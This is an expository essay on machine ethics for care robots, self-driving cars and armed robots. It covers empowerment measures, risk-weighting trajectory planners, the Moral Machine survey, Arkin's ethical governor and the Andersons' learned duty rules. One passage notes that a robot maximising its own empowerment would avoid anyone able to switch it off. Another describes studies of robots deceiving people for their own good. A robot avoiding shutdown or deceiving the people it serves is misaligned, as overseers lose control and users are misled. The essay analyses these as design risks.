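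If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of different results a person can bring about. A resident who can go to any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot parks in one of the doorways, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If somebody locks her in, only one result is left and her empowerment is zero. Serious injury also reduces her empowerment, and death removes it, so the robot can treat a hole she might fall into as bad even if nobody has assigned a score to holes.

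In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that the person can get past, although no rule mentions lasers. The Conversation article adds that such a robot could push someone out of the way of a falling object but would not lock people up for their own protection, because confinement takes away their options. This is an advantage over a list of harms that covers only falls and collisions.

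Salge and Polani complete their replacement for Asimov's laws with two further measures. Robot empowerment, the robot's ability to affect the world, replaces self-preservation, since a broken robot can do nothing. Transfer empowerment measures how much the human's actions affect what the robot senses. It stands in for obedience because it gives the robot a reason to stay within reach and respond predictably to the human.

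The three measures can conflict. In a computer game, a companion character that maximised a weighted sum of such measures saved itself first, while the player took minor damage, and only then dealt with the player's attackers. Salge and Polani defend this, since the player might well accept a small injury to keep a companion. They argue against putting human empowerment strictly first, because almost every action changes it slightly, so the other two measures would never count. They also ask whether a robot should let every robot on earth be destroyed to save one person from a scratch, as Winfield's rule would require.

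Robot empowerment has a worrying side effect, because a robot that maximised it alone would keep away from anyone who could switch it off. In another simulation, the robot shut down whenever a person came within a set distance, so its empowerment near her fell to zero. A robot maximising only its own empowerment would also avoid people whose movements it could not predict. In a care home, those could well be the residents with tremors or dementia, who need it most. Transfer empowerment is meant to counteract this by keeping the robot close, so the weight given to each measure matters.

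The horizon matters as much here as it did for the consequence engine. If the resident refuses her pills, a robot that looks a few minutes ahead should respect her choice, because forcing her would restrict her now. With a horizon of several months, illness might take away more of her options than briefly forcing her would, and the robot would have a reason to insist. Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation and compare the problem to environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent damage later. Long horizons also require a lot of computation. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten steps.

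A more basic objection is that empowerment doesn't account for what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a robot maximising empowerment can prefer to give someone broad influence over things that serve none of their goals. For example, such a robot would give a resident a remote control that sets her lamp to any of a thousand colours rather than one with four buttons that bring water, coffee, a nurse or her daughter on the telephone. The lamp control provides about 10 bits of empowerment, and the other provides 2.

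Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on goals instead. For each goal *g* that a person might have, the robot estimates *C(g)*, roughly the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The suggested exponent of 2 favours reliability. Four buttons that always work give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each works only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and she has 0 bits, the same as with a single button that always works. Unlike classic empowerment, which assumes that she makes perfect use of whatever she has, the estimate can also allow for human limitations, so a button that a confused resident would never find adds little.

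This solves the lamp problem as long as the list of goals doesn't include a thousand lamp colours. Someone still has to write that list, much as someone had to decide how to score a collision. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking it from what large language models have learned about people in general, so that the robot needs no data on what any particular person wants. Their results so far are theoretical.

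A robot that expands one person's options can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have in 27 to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it did so more often, in 49 to 96% of layouts. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander on the spot.

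Some of this harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it never helped the user. A robot with a duty to rescue only its owner could still leave the bystander trapped.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The researchers gave the two people equal weight, and they say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

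## How should a robot divide risk between people?

Yang and colleagues did not settle whom a robot should put first, a question a self-driving car faces whenever it overtakes a cyclist. Passing close puts most of the risk on the cyclist, while swinging wide shifts it to the passenger and anyone coming the other way. The car can also stay behind the cyclist, which is usually safest but makes the passenger late. The Technical University of Munich points out that a car also affects who bears more risk when it brakes or chooses how much distance to keep.

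Programming the car to minimise total risk is itself an ethical choice, and a utilitarian one. The car would put a large risk on one person whenever this spared other people slightly more risk in total.

### Collision probability times harm

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) combines the least-total-risk rule with four other principles. The planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each would pose to every nearby road user, and picks the one with the best score. It starts again from scratch at each time step, so a near-tie could in principle make it switch back and forth, as Winfield's e-puck did.

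Risk here is collision probability multiplied by harm, much as in an ordinary risk assessment. A neural network predicts where everyone else is likely to go, which gives a collision probability *p* for each road user at each moment. The harm *H* runs from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the worst possible injury. The risk to a road user is the highest value that the product reaches along the path:

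R = max(p × H)

Harm depends heavily on how much the collision changes a person's speed. For a cyclist hit by a car, the change is

Δv = relative speed × m_car/(m_car + m_cyclist)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car going 5 m/s faster than a cyclist hits her from behind, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg together. Her speed changes by about 4.7 m/s and the car's by only 0.3 m/s. The planner estimates harm from these changes using S-shaped curves that the researchers fitted to American crash records, one for pedestrians and cyclists and another for people inside vehicles. The researchers deliberately left age, gender and quality of life out of the model.

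### Five principles

The least-total-risk principle uses the average risk to the *n* road users, which ranks paths in the same order as the total:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n

To treat road users equally, the planner calculates J_E, the average difference in risk between any two of them. This would be a poor rule on its own, because a car could satisfy it by exposing everybody to the same high risk.

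Protection of the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged the institutions of a society largely by how its worst-off members fare. The planner's version is

J_M = (largest possible H)^γ

The worst-off person is therefore whoever would suffer the greatest harm in any possible collision, however unlikely. The exponent *γ* is at least 1 and *H* is below 1, so a larger exponent shrinks this term, which compensates for leaving out probability.

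The responsibility principle discounts the risk to people who create danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers of heavy vehicles, however well they drive. The discount never reaches 100%, so the car always gives some weight to everyone's risk.

The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if there is no acceptable path below it. The limit can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move.

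The planner adds up the first four principles, giving each a weight. If it has an acceptable path, it also counts comfort and travel time. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the limit, which determine much of the planner's ethics, to public debate.

### Two ways past a cyclist

The principles can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist while a car carrying only its driver approaches from the opposite direction. The probabilities below are far higher than in real traffic, to keep the numbers readable.

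| | Pass close | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|
| Possible collision | 1% chance of hitting the cyclist | 2% chance of hitting the oncoming car |
| Harm to each person hit | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.005 | 0 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 0.003 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.003 |
| Total risk | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Largest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.15 |

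Under the least-total-risk rule, the car should pass close. Under a rule that protects the worst-off, it should swing wide, whether "worst-off" means the person at greatest risk or the person who could suffer the greatest harm. Equal treatment also favours swinging wide, which lowers the average difference in risk from 0.0033 to 0.002.

Taking responsibility into account can reverse the first result. If the oncoming driver is speeding and the planner counts only half the risk to him, the total for swinging wide falls to 0.0045, and under the least-total-risk rule the car now swings wide, towards him. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.004 would rule out the close pass, and a maximum of 0.002 would rule out both manoeuvres, so the car would stay behind the cyclist.

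Simply adding the principles together does not balance them. With equal weights and an exponent of 1, the close pass has a cost of about 0.505, of which 0.5 comes from the largest possible harm, so the other principles hardly affect the total. An exponent of 8 would cut the largest-harm term to 0.004, about the same size as the others.

Now suppose that a collision with the oncoming car would be much worse but much less likely, with a harm of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1%. Swinging wide then has a lower total risk (0.0018) than passing close to the cyclist, and a lower maximum risk to any one person (0.0009). But its largest possible harm is 0.9, which adds 0.43 to the cost even with the exponent of 8, so the planner passes close to the cyclist. It would do so even if the head-on collision were a thousand times less likely. Measuring the worst-off by risk instead of harm would avoid this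 problem, but it would give rare disasters no special weight.

### Results from simulated traffic

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and invented traffic situations. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The selfish planner is a realistic comparison because passengers have an incentive to ride in a car that protects them whatever the risk to others.

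The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero. The ethical planner put significantly less risk on other road users than the selfish planner, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car itself was similar under both planners. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

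In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. The results show that the planner can shift calculated risk, but they are weak evidence that it would reduce injuries.

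In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use the same harm formula and three of the principles to train a simulated car by trial and error. They took the traffic from recordings published by Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Because dangerous moments were rare, the training software replayed them more often than ordinary driving. They report that the car created less ethical risk than with their baseline methods and drove no worse. Their ethical cost treats all road users equally, but their separate reward for good driving deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. A judgement about whose collision matters more can easily enter a planner through a setting like this.

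In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict both vehicles' movements well, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. They also object that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This second objection seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist a much larger change of speed than the car when the two collide.

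Three planners drove a simulated car through 683 scenarios. One minimised the risk to the car, estimated from the car's perspective. Another minimised the risk to other road users, estimated from theirs, and the third minimised both together. Compared with the first planner, the combined one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to other road users worked badly because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting them much better.

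In one merging scenario, the combined planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict the car's movements and waited for a wider one when they could not. This is sensible driving, but the researchers had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of what drivers expect are still at an early stage. The planner also gives everyone's risk equal weight when adding it up. It therefore still minimises total risk, though with better estimates, and gives the worst-off no extra protection.

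### The Moral Machine

A better-known approach to the ethics of self-driving cars starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) turned the problem into an online game. Each round showed a car that was certain to kill somebody, and the player chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one round, the brakes have failed and three elderly people are crossing against a red light. Staying on course kills them, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, one of them a boy.

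Each session had 13 such accidents, which differed in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

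Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The players chose to visit the website, so they are not a representative sample of any country's population.

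The game also forced people to choose a victim. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a smaller survey by Bigman and Gray that let people ask for equal treatment instead. When they had this option, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. A recent book reports that most participants still wanted to save the larger group. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and thinks the book reversed the figures. If so, 81.6% preferred equal treatment even when the groups differed in size.

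### The German rules

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. This prohibition contradicts the Moral Machine players' preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues do not conclude that governments should follow the players' preferences, but they warn of a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

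The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under it. The commission reconciles these by looking at the time before an accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. It compares the programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody can tell who will be harmed. The argument holds only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally.

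The commission's condition is demanding. If everyone cycled on some days and drove on others, the close pass in the example might be in everyone's interest, since it has the lower total risk. But someone who only ever cycles would bear the added risk every time and never benefit from it. A rule that minimises total risk therefore fails the commission's test for her, even though it minimises injuries overall.

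The commission could not agree on what to do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought saving as many as possible would be reasonable, but asked for further study. A care robot with two residents calling for help is in a similar position, but it may be able to save only one, whichever one it chooses.

The ban on personal features would also be awkward in a care home. A robot squeezing between a nurse and a resident with a walking frame should leave more room on the resident's side, because a bump could break her hip. That requires taking her physical constitution into account. A planner that compares risks uses the same formula to decide how much room to give a frail person and whom to hit, though the two choices seem very different. Leaving frailty out of the formula prevents discrimination but also makes the planner underestimate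 the harm to the resident.

One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted cars to treat all road users equally, whatever their wealth or social identity. Another wanted cars to protect vulnerable road users as well as their own occupants by adjusting how they drive at junctions and when merging. These views are compatible if a car may consider how easily a person could be hurt without valuing some lives more than others.

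### Rare dilemmas and ordinary overtaking

The usual objection to trolley problems is that a car will hardly ever face one. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often human drivers face them, since drivers who die cannot report it and those who survive may not have noticed. They add that society should agree on a rule even if the cases are rare. This is a good reason to have a rule, but not to make it the main focus of the subject.

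A more serious problem is that the game gives players information that a car does not have. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes cannot count the people in front of them. They also cannot predict with certainty what will happen if the car swerves.

Hölzer concludes that a car facing a crash should brake by default. The United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping comes close to this, allowing the car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause another collision, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Braking is the closest a car can get to a safe state, and it avoids choosing a new victim. But it isn't neutral, since a sudden stop endangers the people in the car behind.

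Braking also doesn't settle how much room the car should leave a cyclist, because the car chooses that earlier. Suppose a fleet of cars overtakes 20 million cyclists a year, and a software change makes the cars pass slightly closer, raising the chance of a collision by one in a million each time. No single overtaking would look like a dilemma, but the fleet would hit about 20 more cyclists a year. Awad and colleagues accept that cars must divide risk in these more common situations, though their survey asked only about cases where death was certain. Engineers can't work out how much room to leave a cyclist from a preference for saving five people over one.

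### What a robotaxi company publishes

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. There were also 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 84% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. These separate figures are useful because, as Hölzer warns, a car can crash less often overall while shifting harm from its occupants to people outside. Waymo's cars appear to be safer than human drivers for all three groups.

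The evidence for the most serious crashes is based on small numbers. Waymo estimates a reduction of 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but that analysts note the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

These figures do not show how Waymo's software weighs a passenger's risk against a cyclist's. A planner that favoured its passengers could also do well in a comparison with human drivers, because avoiding a collision protects everyone involved. The Munich team published its code, so anyone can change the weights and see which path the planner picks. To judge a commercial car in the same way, an outsider would need to know, for example, how much room it leaves a cyclist when another car is coming and when the road is clear.

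## What should a robot do when its duties conflict?

A driving planner can compare risks directly because each one is somebody's chance of injury. When the care-home resident refuses her pills, the robot has to weigh her health against her right to decide, and crash records can't be used to set the relative weight of the two. Some researchers have responded by writing rules that a machine may never break. Others have collected experts' judgments on particular cases and used a program to infer from them when one duty should override another.

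### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known attempt to write such rules for armed robots. His team's ethical governor checks each attack the robot proposes and blocks it if it would break the laws of war or the rules of the mission. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within limits. Like a safety filter, the ethical governor sits between the robot's controller and the hardware that carries out the controller's commands.

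Each rule includes a condition that software can check. For the rule protecting cultural sites, the condition is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor then goes through three steps:

1. It checks the prohibitions. If the condition of even one is true, it blocks the attack.
2. It looks for an obligation, such as a mission rule to attack enemy convoys. If none applies, it blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it.
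3. It checks proportionality, meaning that the harm to bystanders must not be excessive for the importance of the target. It searches for a way of attacking that keeps this harm low, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great.

The third step needs a definition of "excessive". The prototype gives each target a grade from 1 to 5 and looks up the permitted damage in a table. Grade 1 allows no harm to bystanders, grade 2 a low level and grade 5 a high level. Arkin's team made these values up for its tests. In a real system, choosing them would involve much of the ethical decision-making, as choosing the weights does in the Munich driving planner.

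The team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft whose controller proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It was prohibited from allowing any attack that would hit the hospital, but it treated harm to the people in the taxi only as something to weigh in its decision.

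These tests show that the software can apply its rules to facts it already has. Telling soldiers from civilians is probably the harder problem, and Arkin's team assumed that the robot could do it accurately enough.

### Governor or adviser?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the comparison with Watt's governor is misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a steady speed and has no reason to disable the governor, but an army may badly want to take a shot that an ethical governor blocks. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, reports that Matthias also points out that the military can override the governor when it considers the need great enough. He therefore thinks the device should be called an ethical adviser.

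In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) openly discuss the consequences of the override and present a "responsibility advisor", a program that advises the operator before a mission. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message to review after an override, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. This review would make misuse easier to punish, but the override still leaves the final decision with the person the governor was supposed to restrain, so Matthias's name for it seems fair. However, an override is not always a flaw. A nurse should be able to overrule a care robot that has misread a situation, provided somebody can later find out who overruled it and why.

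Matthias also objects that many military rules are too vague to program. One rule for troops in Kosovo allowed force against a person who "commits or is about to commit an act which endangers life". To apply it, a robot would have to judge what people intend. Finally, he objects that a soldier can refuse an immoral order out of conscience, whereas the governor can refuse only on grounds that somebody has programmed into it.

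In an interview for Robohub, Arkin said that his group had also developed an "intervening" ethical governor for health care. The move from war to care is a large one because a care robot often has no equivalent of the original governor's safe state, which is to hold fire when in doubt. Holding fire can cost lives too, but it was always acceptable in the tests.

### Learning from four refusals

Michael and Susan Anderson wanted a machine that could choose the best action as well as block bad ones. They first wrote JEREMY, a program that applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Its user rates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products and recommends the action with the highest total. The Andersons gave up this approach because it could recommend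 killing one person to save five.

They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie* duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and relied on intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to learn such a procedure from experts' intuitions. Their program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

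MedEthEx scores both actions on preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. For example, if accepting the refusal would probably lead to severe harm, accepting scores −2 on preventing harm and trying again scores +2. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the decision to refuse is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous decision requires an understanding of the situation and freedom from both outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

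The harm at stake and the loss of benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe. The decision is either fully autonomous or not. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and the researchers trained the program on four of them. The last three columns show how much better the right action scores than the wrong one.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
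| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is depressed and resigned to it | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

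No positive weights for harm (*h*), benefit (*b*) and autonomy (*a*) would let a robot reach these verdicts by adding up weighted scores. The religious patient's case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*), so autonomy must outweigh the other two duties together by more than a third. But the cancer patient's case requires *a* < *h* + *b*, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two together.

MedEthEx therefore learns minimum differences between two actions on each duty instead of weights. It starts with a rule so general that every action beats every other, so the rule gives both the right verdict and its opposite in every training case. The program raises the minimum differences until the wrong verdicts disappear, and adds an alternative condition whenever this would also remove a right one. The resulting rule is that a health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the patient's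 decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a large loss of benefit.

This principle is clear, and the program can show which cases support each part of it. The Andersons regard it as a discovery, but with only 18 cases, an ethicist could have written out every verdict by hand. Under the principle, all nine fully autonomous refusals are accepted and seven of the other nine are challenged, so the verdict depends almost entirely on somebody's judgement of whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

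### When should the robot tell the nurse?

A robot that reminds people to take their pills faces a similar choice. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a rule learned for this purpose. Scores for harm and autonomy now run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2. The robot subtracts the scores for saying nothing from those for telling a nurse. Telling the nurse is better if any of these conditions holds:

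- The difference in harm is at least 1.
- The difference in benefit is at least 3.
- The differences in harm, benefit and autonomy are at least −1, −3 and −1 respectively.

Suppose the care-home resident refuses three different pills. The scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

| Pill | Tell the nurse | Say nothing | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would make her slightly more comfortable | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accept her refusal |
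| Would make her much more comfortable | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 | Tell the nurse |
| Would prevent harm to her health | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Tell the nurse |

The scores also change with time. As the Andersons explain in Scientific American, a doctor tells the robot when the pill is due, how much harm or loss of benefit could result from missing it, and how many hours that would take. Suppose that missing the third pill does its full harm after four hours and that the scores change at a steady rate. The difference in harm then grows by 0.5 an hour, so the robot accepts her refusal for two hours and then emails the nurse. If the large benefit of the second pill disappears over eight hours, the robot waits for six. It uses the same kind of comparison to decide when to remind her.

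The Andersons put an early version of this system on a NAO robot. They also imagine how a more capable robot would spend its day in a care home. It reminds a resident to take a pill that will make him more comfortable, but he is deep in conversation and says he will take it later. Little is at stake yet, so the robot goes back to its rounds. When it reminds him a second time, he is close to being in considerable pain without the pill. He ignores the robot again, so it explains the problem and then goes to find a nurse.

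*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) extended the method to six actions and seven duties, including a duty to keep the robot ready for use. In the paper's example, a patient is due a reminder, and giving it scores +1 for honouring commitments, −1 for readiness and −1 for doing good. Adding up the scores would leave reminding, recharging and looking for another task tied at −1, but under the learned principle the robot chooses to remind the patient.

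The reminder rule is more paternalistic than the rule for doctors. A doctor using MedEthEx would accept a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient was likely to die. The robot tells the nurse whenever the difference in harm reaches 1, whatever the score for autonomy, and its scale has no separate value for a fully autonomous decision. It will therefore report even a resident who understands the risk and refuses the pill on religious grounds. Telling the nurse is milder than pressuring the resident to take the pill, since the nurse can respect the refusal, but the resident may not want the staff to know about it.

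Home robots already do some of this work. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a tabletop robot that keeps track of its user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

### Few cases and divided experts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) turned the method into a general tool. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a duty or a finer scale that distinguishes them. The tool starts with no list of duties, so it is easier to apply to a new field than a fixed set of rules.

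A rule learned from a handful of cases can still fail badly outside them. Anderson and Anderson used six cases to teach GenEth when a car should take control from its driver. Under the resulting rule, taking control is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and leaving the driver in control is better if that does more to prevent harm to people. If the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, both conditions hold, so the rule ranks each action above the other. An extra case would fix this, but someone has to think of that case first. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule covers only part of what such a car would need.

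They tested rules for four subjects by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and the answers to those show how far the other ethicists shared the original verdicts but are weak evidence of how well the rules extend to new cases. On every question, though, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program. They disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal, the problem the Andersons had started with.

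In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to any use of intuitions as training data. They cite evidence that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions and argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, since it comes from research on whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

Hooker and Kim also criticise the scoring of autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. They argue that the violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, compared with −2 if there were a single shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a system that added up its scores, but the Andersons' rules don't add them up. In MedEthEx, a difference of 3 in autonomy decides the case, however large the opposing benefit.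 A better criticism is that all of MedEthEx's training cases involve a single patient, so they provide no guidance on conflicts between people.

Hooker and Kim propose instead that a robot violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with a plan she has coherent reasons for. If a woman intends to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't seen does not interfere with her plan. Similarly, a robot could correct a resident who refuses her pills because she thinks they are sweets. This is an attractive way to separate help from paternalism, but the robot would have to find out a person's reasons, which she may not want to give.

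The Andersons argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. In the pill case, a robot that is unsure whether to report a refusal might refer the question to a nurse, but in doing so it would report the refusal.

### May a robot deceive someone for her own good?

The resident might take her pills if the robot falsely told her that her daughter had asked her to. The Andersons' reminder rule scores harm, benefit and autonomy but has no separate score for honesty, so a designer could easily overlook the lie. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked people about deception in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. In one scenario, an older adult becomes frustrated while learning to sort pills, and some deception might keep her at the task. In the other, a child becomes frustrated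 while playing Connect Four, and the robot or an adult could let the child win by playing badly or overlooking cheating.

In early 2020 the researchers surveyed 100 lay people online and 22 ethics experts. The lay people gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to five ethical theories and could also reply "uncertain". Both groups considered a mild case, in which the adult and the child had each made one mistake, and a serious one, in which the adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row.

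Chen and colleagues tested whether people treated the two scenarios differently. They looked only at people who would allow deception in one scenario but not the other, and calculated how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. By convention, a probability below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Basis for the answer | Mild case | Serious case |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people's own opinions | 0.055 | below 0.001 |
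| Utilitarianism (the best overall consequences) | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics (duties that hold for everyone) | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory (fair treatment, after Rawls) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care (the needs of people who depend on us) | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do) | 0.125 | 0.008 |

In the serious case, lay people were significantly less willing to allow deception about pills than about the game, and so were experts using any theory except social justice. In the mild case, only experts using the ethics of care showed a significant difference. This contrast between theories is weak evidence because there were so few experts. A p-value of 0.031 means that six experts distinguished between the scenarios, all in the same direction, and a p-value of 0.063 means that five did. The ethics of care and Kantian ethics therefore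 differed by a single expert.

The researchers suggest that people were stricter about the pills because mistakes with medicine can be dangerous. This is plausible, but the scenarios also differ in the person's age and the task. A survey about an older adult playing Connect Four would help separate these explanations.

The experts answered "uncertain" 22% of the time for the pills and 38% for the game, and the researchers left these answers out of the analysis. The survey is part of a project to build a robot that can switch between ethical theories. Such a robot would need a way to choose a theory, and that choice could matter as much as what the theory recommended. The robot would also often be using a theory whose advice experts find unclear.

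### A knife or a painkiller

A household robot may have to decide whether to fetch something that its user could misuse. *Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behaviour tree, a branching series of checks that the robot works through in a fixed order. The checks cover the user's recent requests and emotional state, the type of object, the situation and, for some objects, ownership. The robot fetches the object only if the request passes every check that applies.

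A request for a dangerous object such as a knife starts a 30-minute cool-down period. A request for a mind-altering substance, including medicines people can overdose on, starts a four-hour one. During these periods the robot checks further requests more strictly and refuses some altogether, such as any request involving vehicles after one for a mind-altering substance. It also charts the user's mood by how pleasant and how intense it is. In most cases, the robot won't give knives or such medicines to a user who appears extremely angry. It applies extra checks if a user appears deeply sad, partly to reduce the risk of suicide.

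When a woman in tears asks for a knife, the robot might check that she is in the kitchen and ask what she wants it for. She could lie, but the question at least gives her a moment to reconsider. If the robot refuses, anyone can follow its decision tree to see why.

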